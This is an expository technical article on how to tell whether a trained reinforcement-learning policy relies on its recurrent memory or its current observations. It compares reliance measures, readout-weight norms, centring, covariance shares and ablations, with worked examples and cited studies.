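# Which inputs a trained reinforcement-learning policy relies on: evidence from readout weights and ablations

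## What it means for a policy to rely on its memory or on its observations

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, by reward. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment (a camera image, say, or a list of joint angles), takes an action $a_t$, and gets a reward $r_t$, which is a number. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns whatever it has available at that step into an action, or into a probability for each action. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the total reward of an episode:

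$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

The policy is written $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets $\gamma$ to 0.997, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 74% of its value.

In some tasks, the current observation contains everything needed to choose the next action. For example, a driver who has to stop at red lights needs to see the light but doesn't need to remember the previous street. Such a task is called a Markov decision process. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) restates the textbook result that these tasks always have an optimal policy that is memoryless, meaning that it maps the current observation alone to an action.

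Suppose the driver asks the way and is told "left at the end of the road". Nothing visible at the junction shows which way to turn, so a driver who has forgotten the directions can only guess. This is partial observability, where the current observation leaves out information relevant to the choice of action. The T-Maze, one of the tasks used in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022), poses the same problem. The agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down from a distant crossroads. The agent then walks down a corridor, 50 cells long in one set-up, and has to turn towards the treasure at the end. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 4, which is worth about 1.46 at the start with the paper's discount factor of 0.98.

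How much memory a task needs depends on what its designer counts as an observation. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that one frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. DQN, the Atari-playing agent they were modifying, avoided this problem by taking the last four frames as its input. With four frames, Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any partially observable games among the 49 that DQN's makers had studied. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, call tasks like these weak because a few recent observations are enough for near-optimal play. In a strong task, such as the T-Maze with a long corridor, the relevant information can lie anywhere in the episode.

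Stacking frames becomes clumsy when the wait is long, so many agents carry a recurrent state instead. This is a vector of fixed length, $h_t$, which the network updates at every step. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, give the usual form, here with $g$ for the readout:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},o_t),\qquad y_t=g(h_t)$$

The readout is the last trained part of the network, often a single linear layer, and it turns features into action scores $y_t$. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes a common interpretation of the recurrent state $h_t$ as a compressed belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden situation based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. A good recurrent state could hold such a belief, but whether a particular trained policy acts on it depends first on how the designer has wired the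 network.

### Series and parallel wiring

In a series wiring, the observation affects the action only through the recurrent state. Hausknecht and Stone's agent is the classic example. An 84×84 image passes through three convolutional layers into an LSTM (long short-term memory, a kind of recurrent layer). A linear layer then turns the LSTM's output into one Q-value per action, which estimates the return that would follow that action.

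In a parallel wiring the readout receives the observation and the state side by side. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a car-racing agent this way. An encoder compresses each frame to a vector $z_t$ of 32 numbers. A recurrent network, which they trained to predict the next $z$, carries $h_t$. The controller is one linear layer on top of both:

$$a_t=W_c\,[z_t\;\,h_t]+b_c=W_z z_t+W_h h_t+b_c$$

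The right-hand form splits the matrix into two weight blocks, one for each group of inputs. The published count is 867 parameters. Three are biases, one for each of the car's controls (steering, acceleration, brake), which leaves 288 weights per control, 32 for the frame and 256 for the state.

"The agent ignores its state" means different things in these two designs. For the racing agent, it can mean that $h_t$ makes no difference to $a_t$, which $W_h=0$ would guarantee. Such an agent would steer by the current frame alone. This reading works because the recurrent network updates after the controller acts, so $h_t$ is computed from $h_{t-1}$, $z_{t-1}$ and $a_{t-1}$, without the current frame.

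In a series wiring the same sentence about $h_t$ would be absurd, since an agent that ignored $h_t$ would be blind as well as forgetful. The thing to test is $h_{t-1}$. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common recurrent layer, shows why. Its update, with $u_t$ and $q_t$ for two gates whose entries lie between 0 and 1, is

$$\tilde h_t=\tanh\big(Wo_t+U(q_t\odot h_{t-1})+b\big),\qquad h_t=(1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}+u_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

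where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose training drives $u_t$ close to 1 and $q_t$ close to 0. Then $h_t\approx\tanh(Wo_t+b)$, a function of the current observation and nothing else. Every action still passes through the "memory" vector, and wiping that vector just before the readout would wreck the agent, yet the policy is memoryless for all practical purposes. With $u_t$ close to 0 the opposite happens: $h_t\approx h_{t-1}$, and the current observation hardly gets in. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to hold $o_t$ fixed, change $h_{t-1}$, recompute $h_t$, and look at the action.

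Many agents fit neither pattern neatly. Hafner and colleagues' agent, DreamerV3, looks parallel because its action network reads $h_t$ and $z_t$ together. But its encoder draws $z_t$ from a distribution $q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$ that depends on both the state and the raw input $x_t$. So $z_t$, which looks like the observation, also carries some memory, and removing $h_t$ only from the action network's input would not make the agent memoryless. In the recurrent agents in *POPGym Arcade*, the current observation reaches the action both through the state, which already includes it, and through a skip connection around the recurrent layer. For designs like these, a claim about "the state" or "the observation" needs to specify the vector and where in the network the experimenter intervened.

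### Three meanings of reliance

When someone reports that an agent remembers where it has been, plans with an internal model, or benefits from an added memory module, they assume that the policy's actions depend on the component in question. But a component can hold useful information without affecting what the agent does. *MemJev* (2026), a paper on a robot policy with visual memory, asks, "Is the recurrent state used as memory?" That question has at least three readings.

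**Reliance in action** is the degree to which the policy's choice changes when the state changes and everything else stays put. Write $h$ for the state the agent actually has and $h'$ for a replacement (in a series wiring, both stand for the previous step's state). Then

$$D=\mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t,h),\;\pi(\cdot\mid o_t,h')\big)\Big]$$

where $d$ is some measure of the difference between two action distributions. A frequent choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)}$. It becomes infinite if the second distribution rules out an action that the first allows, so for policies that always pick one definite action the total variation distance, $\frac12\sum_a|p(a)-p'(a)|$, is easier to work with. It runs from 0 to 1, and for such policies its average is just the share of steps on which the action changes.

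In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) define memory length, a stricter, all-or-nothing measure related to $D$. A policy's memory length is the smallest $n$ such that, given the last $n$ observations and actions, the next action does not depend on the rest of the history. They distinguish this from context length, the amount of history the network receives, since a policy that receives a thousand steps may have a memory length of 1.

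There is also a version with derivatives. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, differentiate the policy's later outputs with respect to each earlier observation, take the average size $w_t$ of those derivatives as the influence of step $t$, and report the weighted average lag over a window of $T$ steps:

$$\hat\rho_T=\frac{\sum_{t} w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_{t} w_t}$$

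The result is in steps, which makes agents easy to compare. It measures the distance of the influence but not its strength, because multiplying every $w_t$ by the same small number leaves the result unchanged. A derivative also describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, whereas $D$ can use a replacement as different as the experimenter likes.

**Reliance in return** is the amount of reward the agent loses when it has to act without its state:

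$$\Delta J=J(\pi)-J(\pi_{h\to h'})$$

Here $\pi_{h\to h'}$ is the same trained network with the replacement applied throughout the episode. The measurement has to run in closed loop, with the altered policy choosing the actions, because one different action changes what the agent observes next. A small $D$ can therefore produce a large $\Delta J$, for example if the few altered actions occur at junctions in a maze, while a large $D$ can produce little or no $\Delta J$.

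**Need for memory** is a property of the task, and no trained agent appears in its definition:

$$G=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_1}J(\pi)$$

$\Pi$ contains every policy that may use the whole history, and $\Pi_1$ contains only the memoryless ones. In a fully observable task $G=0$. Under partial observability $G$ can be arbitrarily large, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show with a small example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. The example has two hidden states that look identical, and two actions. The correct action, which is different in each state, gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives −1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that alternates its actions makes at most one mistake and then receives 1 at every step, so with $\gamma=0.9$ its return is at least $-1+9=8$. But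 alternating requires memory of the last action, or of the time. A memoryless policy that always picks the same action gets at best $1-9=-8$, and the best memoryless policy, a coin toss at each step, averages 0. The gap grows in proportion to the rewards.

For larger tasks, $G$ is hard to determine. Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient general method. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites this proof but adds that memoryless policies often do fairly well in partially observable tasks. Intuition is also unreliable. In Repeat First, a benchmark task in which the agent must recall a value from the start of the episode, Ni and colleagues (2023) report that an optimal policy has a memory length of 2, even though episodes last up to 831 steps. Presumably, an agent that answered correctly one step ago can copy that answer.

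The practical substitute is to train agents with different amounts of information and compare their returns. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, illustrate this with the game Battleship on a 5×5 grid. In the first version, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. In the second, it sees all its past hits and misses, which amounts to perfect memory, and in the third it also sees the ships. For $G$, the relevant comparison is between the first two versions, because memory can't show an agent where an untouched ship lies. Even then, the measured gap may have other causes. On some simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with part of the observation hidden scored higher than memoryless agents that could see everything, a difference that lack of information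 can't explain.

A small invented task shows how much the three quantities can differ. At the start of each episode, a lamp shows red or green and a bell rings or stays silent, all at even odds. The agent then makes ten presses, choosing one of three buttons each time. If the lamp was red, each press of button 1 earns a reward of 1. If it was green, each press of button 2 or 3 does. Other presses earn nothing, and rewards are not discounted. In the lit version of the task, the lamp stays on throughout. In the dark version, it goes out before the first press. To test reliance, the experimenter replaces the agent's state at every press with the state from the same point in another randomly chosen episode.

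| Agent | Task | Reliance in action ($D$, total variation) | Reliance in return ($\Delta J$) | Need for memory ($G$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lamp; on green, presses 2 if the bell rang and 3 if it did not | Lit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Stores the first colour and never consults the lamp again | Lit | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always presses 2 | Dark | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The bell-listener's memory affects its behaviour but not its score. The colour-storing agent would lose half its return without its state, even though its task doesn't require memory. The agent that always presses 2 doesn't use memory, even though memory is worth five points in its task. An experimenter who measured one column and used the result to report on another would be wrong about at least one of these agents.

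The columns constrain each other a little. If no replacement changes an action, the return cannot fall. If an agent gets a higher return than any memoryless policy could, removing its memory must lower its return, provided the replacement carries no information about the episode, including how far it has run. In the example with two identical-looking states, knowing whether the step is odd or even is nearly all the memory an agent needs. The table shows that the reverse inferences fail.

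Trained agents show the same separation. In the fully observable versions of the *POPGym Arcade* games, $G$ is zero and the skip connection lets the agents easily bypass their memory, but Wang and colleagues found that the agents' value estimates were still sensitive to observations from throughout the episode. In the most favourable case they report, a pole-balancing game, old observations that carried no useful information still accounted for roughly half of the measured influence. They also recorded an episode, added noise to one observation, and found that the noise could alter the action a recurrent agent preferred 50 steps later. Because they kept the recorded episode fixed, this is evidence of reliance in action but does not show how the noise would have affected return.

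Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured return on the standard CartPole task, where balancing the pole takes almost no history. They took agents trained with their full history and rebuilt the recurrent state at each step from the current observation alone, and performance dropped. They suggest that the networks had probably come to use the second-to-last observation, so removing it put them in a situation they had not encountered in training. If so, $\Delta J$ is above zero in a task where $G$ is close to zero, and the drop measures how much these particular networks learned to rely on the earlier observation.

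## Reading the readout weights: from raw size to contribution

Measuring $D$ or $\Delta J$ requires running the agent with something altered, but inspecting the learned weights requires only the saved network. In a parallel wiring with a linear readout, like the car-racing controller, one group of weight columns multiplies the observation and another multiplies the recurrent state. The relative size of the weights in these two groups is a poor measure of reliance without several corrections, and the most important correction requires data from the running agent.

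### Block norms and the number of inputs

For an agent with $K$ actions, the readout is

$$y_t=W_o\,o_t+W_h\,h_t+b$$

where $W_o$ has $n_o$ columns and $W_h$ has $n_h$. The usual measure of a block's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\lVert W_h\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n_h}(W_h)_{kj}^2}$$

A block with more entries tends to have a larger norm for that reason alone. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller has 32 weights per control for the frame and 256 for the state. If all of them were the same size, the norm of the state block would be $\sqrt{256/32}\approx2.8$ times that of the observation block. A layer of random weights would show about the same ratio before any training. Dividing by the square root of the number of entries removes this effect and gives the root mean square weight per input:

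$$r_h=\frac{\lVert W_h\rVert_F}{\sqrt{K\,n_h}}$$

After this correction, $r_h$ describes a typical single weight, so it helps assess whether training favoured individual state inputs over individual observation inputs. It doesn't measure how far the state as a whole moves the score, because many small weights can add up. With equal weights and independent, equally variable inputs, 256 inputs produce eight times as much variance in the score as 32 do.

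### Removing what all the actions share

Many policies turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(k\mid x_t)=\frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_m e^{y_m}}$$

Here $x_t$ stands for $o_t$ and $h_t$ together. Now add the same vector $v$ to every action's row of weights. Each score rises by $v^\top x_t$, and the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{y_k+v^\top x_t}}{\sum_m e^{y_m+v^\top x_t}}=\frac{e^{v^\top x_t}\,e^{y_k}}{e^{v^\top x_t}\sum_m e^{y_m}}=\pi(k\mid x_t)$$

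The policy is identical for every possible input, yet the norm of the matrix can be as large as you like. Here is an invented readout with one observation input and one state input:

| Action | Weight on $o$ | Weight on $h$ | Centred weight on $o$ | Centred weight on $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 10 | −1 | 0 |

The raw norms are 1.4 for the observation and 17.3 for the state, a ratio of 12 to 1 in favour of an input that has no effect on the policy. The remedy is to centre the weights, which means subtracting the average row from each row before measuring anything:

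$$\tilde w_k=w_k-\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K}w_m$$

Of all the matrices that give the same softmax policy, the centred one has the smallest norm. Its squared norm is proportional to the sum of the squared differences between every pair of rows, and the policy depends only on differences between rows.

Agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value need the same treatment, for a slightly different reason. Adding the same amount to every action's Q-value changes the values but not the agent's choice. A Q-network such as Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent agent might well have large weights shared across actions, because some situations are better than others whatever the agent does next.

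Without centring, an analyst could mistake a state that helps predict the return for a state that helps choose the action. Continuous controls such as steering and braking need no centring, since each output is itself an action.

### Multiplying by what the inputs do

A weight has an effect only in combination with the values its input takes. Consider the difference between two actions' scores, with weights $w=(w_o,w_h)$ equal to one row minus the other, so that the shared part has already dropped out. The state's contribution to that difference is $w_h^\top h_t$. How much it varies from moment to moment is

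$$\operatorname{Var}(w_h^\top h)=w_h^\top\,\Sigma_{hh}\,w_h$$

where $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of the state, which an experimenter estimates from states logged while the agent runs. If the entries of the state are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$, each weight times its input's standard deviation, squared and added up. The raw norm gives the same answer only when the inputs are uncorrelated and all have a standard deviation of 1.

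Suppose the score difference is $0.5\,o+5\,h$, where $o$ has a standard deviation of 4 and $h$ has one of 0.02. The weight on $h$ is 10 times the weight on $o$, but the contribution from $o$ has a standard deviation of $0.5\times4=2$, which is 20 times the $5\times0.02=0.1$ from $h$. If each input were measured in units of its own standard deviation, the same policy would have weights of 2 on $o$ and 0.1 on $h$.

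Replacing $h$ with its value from another random moment would change the agent's action on about 2% of steps, while replacing $o$ would change it on about 50%, as often as choosing at random would. These estimates assume that the two inputs are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, and that the agent always takes the action with the higher score.

Something close to this happens in trained agents. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained small policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to work out each task from the weights. One task was MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car's velocity had first-layer weights of up to ±17, while no other input had a weight above 0.8. But velocity stays within ±0.07, so even at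 full speed its largest weight contributes only about $17\times0.07\approx1.2$. The car's position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, so a weight of 0.8 on it could contribute almost 1. The 21-to-1 ratio in the weights would then nearly disappear in the contributions. In the two of five attempts where Claude named the task correctly, it inferred from the huge weights that the input must have a tiny range.

Some training set-ups remove part of the problem by rescaling the observations. The code for *Hidden States as Value Gradients* divides each observation by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which makes weights on different observations roughly comparable. But it doesn't rescale the recurrent state. A GRU's entries stay between −1 and 1, and an entry that stays near 0.3 throughout an episode contributes almost no variation, even if its weight is large.

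### Each block's share of the score

Often the two contributions are correlated, and then their variances don't add up to the variance of the score. A covariance share deals with the bookkeeping. The score difference, apart from its constant, is the sum of the two contributions, so its variance is the covariance of each contribution with that sum, added together. Dividing by the total gives each block a share:

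$$s_h=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_h^\top h,\;w^\top x)}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top x)}=\frac{w_h^\top\Sigma_{hh}w_h+w_h^\top\Sigma_{ho}w_o}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}$$

and likewise for $s_o$, with $s_o+s_h=1$. With more than two actions, use the centred rows and sum the top and bottom of the fraction over actions before dividing. In the 0.5/5 example, with uncorrelated inputs, the shares are 99.75% for $o$ and 0.25% for $h$.

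A share can be negative. Suppose the observation's contribution has variance 4, the state's has variance 1, and their covariance is −1.5. The score's variance is $4+1-3=2$, so the shares are $2.5/2=125\%$ and $-0.5/2=-25\%$. The state's contribution tends to offset the observation's. Freezing the state would double the score's variance, so the state affects the score despite its negative share. With a covariance of −1, the state's share would be zero, but freezing the state would still change the scores.

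A share is also not proportional to how much the policy's actions depend on the input. Under the assumptions used above for the flipped choices, replacing the state changes the action with probability $\arccos(1-s_h)/\pi$. A 10% share corresponds to a change in about 14% of choices and a 1% share to a change in about 4.5%, so small shares matter more than their size suggests.

Contributions matter less when one action is far ahead. If a constant of 6 is added to the score difference in the 0.5/5 example, the observation still has 99.75% of the variance, but the first action is now chosen on more than 99.8% of steps, and replacing $o$ changes only about 0.3% of choices. (The signal-to-bias ratio in the dispute over cultured neurons playing Doom also concerns how an input's effect compares with a constant.) Kundu produced an extreme case by training a MountainCar policy on a short-sighted reward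 for moving right. The policy pushed right at every step and never reached the flag in 1,024 episodes. In the states it visited, neither position nor velocity affected the action, however large their contributions.

The result also depends on which time steps are used to compute $\Sigma$. In a T-Maze with a 50-cell corridor, the agent needs its memory only at the junction, and averaging over the whole episode can hide what happens at that one step. The observation at the junction is the same in every episode, so it contributes no variance there and the state accounts for all of it. It therefore makes sense to compute shares separately for the steps where the agent has to make a decision. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, gives a similar warning about measuring the size of internal signals, which is that the components behind a behaviour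 stay dormant if the data never elicit it. The survey describes such measurements as a first-pass screen for choosing candidates for stricter tests.

### What an exactly zero block proves

If a block is exactly zero after centring, its input cannot affect the choice of action through that path, whatever values the input takes. This follows from the weights alone, without data or assumptions about spread or correlation. The input may still affect the action through another path. In DreamerV3, for example, memory would still reach the action through $z_t$ even if the action network's block for $h_t$ were zero.

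Networks trained in the ordinary way rarely offer such a clean case, because even an input that never varied usually keeps leftover weights from initialisation. The best examples come from networks that nobody trained. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, examined a network for a miniature version of Breakout whose weights the language model GPT-6 Astra had written directly. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and none of them connects the bricks to the output. The network still plays well without using the bricks' positions, averaging about 503 points over 1,000 games. Two language models independently translated it into short programs that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A comparable network trained with PPO has hardly any zero weights, and the median size of its weights is 0.08.

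Sparse designs can leave some inputs unconnected. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) describes control policies made of small lookup tables, where training chooses which input bits each table receives. The paper estimates an input's importance by counting its outgoing connections. A count of zero shows that the policy ignores the input, just as a block of zero weights does. A high count is weaker evidence that the policy relies on the input, since a table can receive a bit and give the same output for both of its values.

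*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) creates the zero block deliberately. It prunes a feature by setting all the first-layer weights of that input to zero, then measures the effect on the policy, for instance how far the patient's probability of survival falls in the model. This is already an ablation, equivalent to feeding the network a constant zero for that input.

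A block's small size alone proves nothing, but if the input's range is known, we can bound the block's effect. Every entry of a GRU's state lies between −1 and 1, so swapping one state for another can change a score difference by at most $2\sum_j|w_j|$. If the best action outscores every other action by more than this bound at some step, no state could change the greedy choice there. The bound is often too loose to be conclusive, since it covers the case where every entry swings between −1 and 1 at once.

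### Readouts with hidden layers

With a hidden layer between the inputs and the scores, the readout becomes

$$y=W^{(2)}\phi(u)+b^{(2)},\qquad u=W^{(1)}x+b^{(1)}$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The first-layer weights now determine how inputs contribute to hidden units, and what happens after that depends on the rest of the network. Two hidden units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel exactly, so an input can have enormous first-layer weights and no effect. With ReLU units, which pass positive values and output zero otherwise, you can double everything coming into a unit and halve everything going out without changing the network's output. If different inputs feed different units, this can reorder the inputs by weight size at will. A first-layer block of exact zeros remains conclusive.

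The natural replacement for a fixed weight is the derivative of the scores with respect to the inputs:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=W^{(2)}\operatorname{diag}\big(\phi'(u)\big)\,W^{(1)}$$

It depends on $u$, and so changes from step to step. A tanh unit that is close to 1 or −1 has a slope near zero, which switches off its inputs for small changes. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) deals with this by averaging over $N$ sampled situations for a policy that runs industrial air compressors:

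$$G_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

where $s_j$ is the $j$-th input. Pressure and the short-term forecast typically come out on top. But this measure has the same problem with units as the raw weights. For a linear policy, $G_j$ is just $|w_j|$, so in the 0.5/5 example it would again favour $h$ by 10 to 1. Multiplying $G_j$ by the standard deviation of input $j$ fixes that, at least for changes small enough that the slope stays about the same.

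Kundu used slopes this way to study a policy that hovered without ever coming down in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Along a recorded episode, one extra unit of vertical speed lowered the score margin for firing the main engine by 27.7, while an extra unit of height lowered it by 2. This supports Claude's diagnosis that the network holds vertical speed at zero and barely responds to height. A full comparison would multiply each slope by how much its input varies, and both inputs vary little while the lander hovers.

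*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) tested how well weight size tracks importance in multilayer networks by comparing the average size of each neuron's weights with a game-theoretic estimate of how much the neuron adds to performance. The two were only weakly related in networks with barely enough neurons for the task. The correlation rose as the networks got larger than necessary, and it was high at any size when training penalised large weights, especially with a penalty on their absolute values. These results are about neurons, so they apply to blocks of inputs only by analogy.

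### Does a readable readout cost performance?

A designer could avoid many of these complications by choosing a linear readout. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* compares three readouts on a simulated cheetah that had to run without access to its velocities. The policy was a GRU with a linear readout, a multilayer readout, or a "selective" readout of the form $C(o_t)\,h_t$, in which the current observation sets the weights on the state. Over ten training runs each, the three reached similar returns, so the linear readout lost little or no performance on this task. All three improved when the researchers added a loss that trains the state to predict how the critic's value estimate would change with the observation. A linear readout may not do as well everywhere. For the paper's humanoid robots, the researchers used a linear readout with the GRU but a multilayer one with the LSTM, having found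 those the most beneficial.

The selective readout has no fixed state block to measure because its weights, $C(o_t)$, depend on the input at each step. Splitting the score into separate contributions can therefore fail completely. For example, if $C(o)=o$, and $o$ and $h$ are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the score is their product. Neither input affects the score when averaged over the other, yet replacing either one with a new random draw flips the choice half the time.

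The linear readout in that experiment has a different limitation. It receives only $h_t$, which already includes the current observation, so its weights can't separate memory from observation. For a GRU the analyst would have to go back into the recurrent layer and its gates. In a linear recurrent layer, $h_t=\bar A h_{t-1}+\bar B o_t$, the separation is easy. With readout matrix $C$,

$$C h_t=(C\bar A)\,h_{t-1}+(C\bar B)\,o_t$$

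and $C\bar A$ and $C\bar B$ are the two blocks to compare, after the same centring and scaling as before. Substituting repeatedly shows that an observation from $k$ steps ago has weight $C\bar A^k\bar B$. This is exact for a single layer with fixed matrices. Where the observation changes the matrices, as in selective state-space models, the products are different at every step.

### Weight plots of trained policies

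Most published readings of policy weights concern the first layer of a multilayer network without a recurrent state. Kundu's Atari policies receive the console's 128 bytes of memory, and for each byte Kundu computed the norm of its 64 first-layer weights. In Breakout the largest norms belong to bytes 99, 109, 70, 101, 105 and 103. Bytes 99 and 101 make sense because they hold the ball's horizontal and vertical position. Byte 72, which tracks the paddle almost perfectly, is not among the six, although a player presumably has to know where its paddle is. Another byte may duplicate it, or it may need only modest weights. Claude picked out nearly the same bytes by reading the weights as text, which confirms that it can judge their size. The norms don't show whether the policy would play differently without those bytes.

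Goworek and colleagues drew first-layer norms as heat maps for policies that see a 10×10 grid, with separate channels for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man are easy to spot. All inputs are 0 or 1, so differences in units are less of a concern here. But a cell that was never active during training keeps its small initial weights, so the researchers describe each map as close to a record of where objects appeared. The inputs a network was exposed to need not be the ones it uses. The colours are also scaled separately for each channel, so the maps cannot show whether the policy relies more on obstacles than on rewards.

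Their Whac-A-Mole game shows that the output layer can also be misleading. The agent hits a mole by choosing the "no-op" action, which had the lowest bias of any action. GPT-6 Astra concluded from the weights that the agent avoids this action. But a low bias only means that the action starts with a lower score than the others, and the inputs can still make its score the highest when the agent needs to hit a mole.

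The most careful use of such a plot comes from an experiment with living animals. In *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan trained agents to steer the worm *C. elegans* towards a target by switching a light on and off. The worms carried light-sensitive proteins in selected neurons. Each agent used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one network to act and another, the critic, to estimate returns. Its input was six numbers from each of 15 camera frames covering five seconds: the sine and cosine of the body angle, the sine and cosine of the head angle, and two coordinates. These 90 inputs fed two layers of 64 units. Twenty independently trained agents voted on each action (30 for some worm strains).

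The researchers plotted every agent's first-layer weights by variable and by frame. The weights on the head and body angles were largest for the most recent frame. This comparison across frames is better founded than most because the sine of the body angle varies about as much in one frame as in another, so the units cancel. However, neighbouring frames are closely correlated. Comparing the weights on the angles with those on the coordinates would be much less reliable.

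Li and colleagues used the plot only to decide which inputs to examine. They then fixed the worm's position and mapped how the probability of switching on the light varied with the latest head and body angles. They based their description of the agents' strategies on this map of the policy's output.

Their caution looks wise given the supplement to *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, which repeats the weight plots for all six modified strains and for agents trained on wild-type worms. The latest angles have larger weights in every case, including the sixth strain, which the agents failed to steer, and the wild-type worms, which no policy could have steered because their neurons didn't respond to the light. This may be because the reward was the change in distance to the target over the next five seconds. The direction a worm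 is facing helps predict that change whether or not the light has any effect, so the critic can use the latest angles in every case, and the acting network learns from the critic.

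## Why weight size can mislead

Weight size can mislead an analyst about what the agent relies on, even after the analyst centres the rows, scales every weight by the spread of its input, and accounts for covariance between the blocks. Inputs may duplicate each other or share noise, very different network weights can compute the same function, and training leaves some weights almost unchanged.

### A state that repeats the observation

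Take an agent with one observation input and one state input, each with a standard deviation of 1, that chooses between two actions by the sign of a score. Suppose the state is an exact copy of the observation, $h=o$, and the weights are 10 and −9. Then

$$10\,o-9\,h=10\,o-9\,o=o$$

This agent always makes the same choice as one with a weight of 1 on $o$ and 0 on $h$. The corrections from the previous section don't reveal that. The contributions have standard deviations of 10 and 9, and the covariance shares are

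$$s_o=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(10\,o,\;o)}{\operatorname{Var}(o)}=10,\qquad s_h=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(-9\,h,\;o)}{\operatorname{Var}(o)}=-9$$

The two weights must add up to 1, but so do the simpler agent's weights of 1 and 0. Any weights of the form $1+c$ and $-c$ would give the same policy. These agents would behave differently only if $h$ and $o$ no longer matched, for example if an experimenter replaced $h$ and left $o$ unchanged.

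Training is unlikely to give an input and its exact copy weights of 10 and −9. Both weights receive the same gradient at every update, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1 and training has to bring their sum to 1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. These more plausible values are just as uninformative, because the gap between them comes from the random starting weights.

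Large opposite weights make more sense when the state is a near copy and the small difference is useful. Suppose $h$ holds the previous observation, $o_{t-1}$. Then

$$10\,o_t-9\,o_{t-1}=o_t+9\,(o_t-o_{t-1})$$

The score is now the current position plus nine times the change since the last step. An agent that has to balance a pole without a speed sensor could use this score. If successive observations have a correlation of 0.99, the score's correlation with $o_t$ is only 0.65, and (assuming normal distributions again) its sign differs from that of $o_t$ on about 27% of steps. So weights of 10 and −9 can occur whether the state is redundant or holds a memory that the agent badly needs.

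To separate these cases, it helps to measure how much the state's contribution still varies when the current observation is held fixed. If the observation predicts the state linearly, that leftover variance is

$$U_h=w_h^\top\big(\Sigma_{hh}-\Sigma_{ho}\Sigma_{oo}^{-1}\Sigma_{oh}\big)w_h$$

For the exact copy, $U_h=0$. For the stored previous observation, $U_h$ is $81\times(1-0.99^2)\approx1.6$, compared with a total score variance of 2.8. When $U_h$ is zero, every score the agent computed in the logged episodes could have been computed from the current observation alone, so in those situations the policy is equivalent to a memoryless one. A positive $U_h$ is weaker evidence, because the extra variation may be too small to change any action.

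### A state with no memory in it

The GRU in the first section whose gates let only the current observation through would also mislead anyone reading the weights. A readout could put all its weight on such a state and none on the observation. Partial cases are just as hard to spot. Consider a simplified recurrent unit with a fixed gate $u$:

$$h_t=(1-u)\,h_{t-1}+u\,o_t$$

If the observations are independent from step to step, the current observation accounts for a fraction $1-(1-u)^2$ of the state's variance, which is 99% for $u=0.9$ and 75% for $u=0.5$. If a readout has a weight of 5 on $h_t$ and 0 on $o_t$, the state's share of the score is 100% for any $u$. That figure is correct, because the state does determine the action, but it doesn't show where the state's contents came from.

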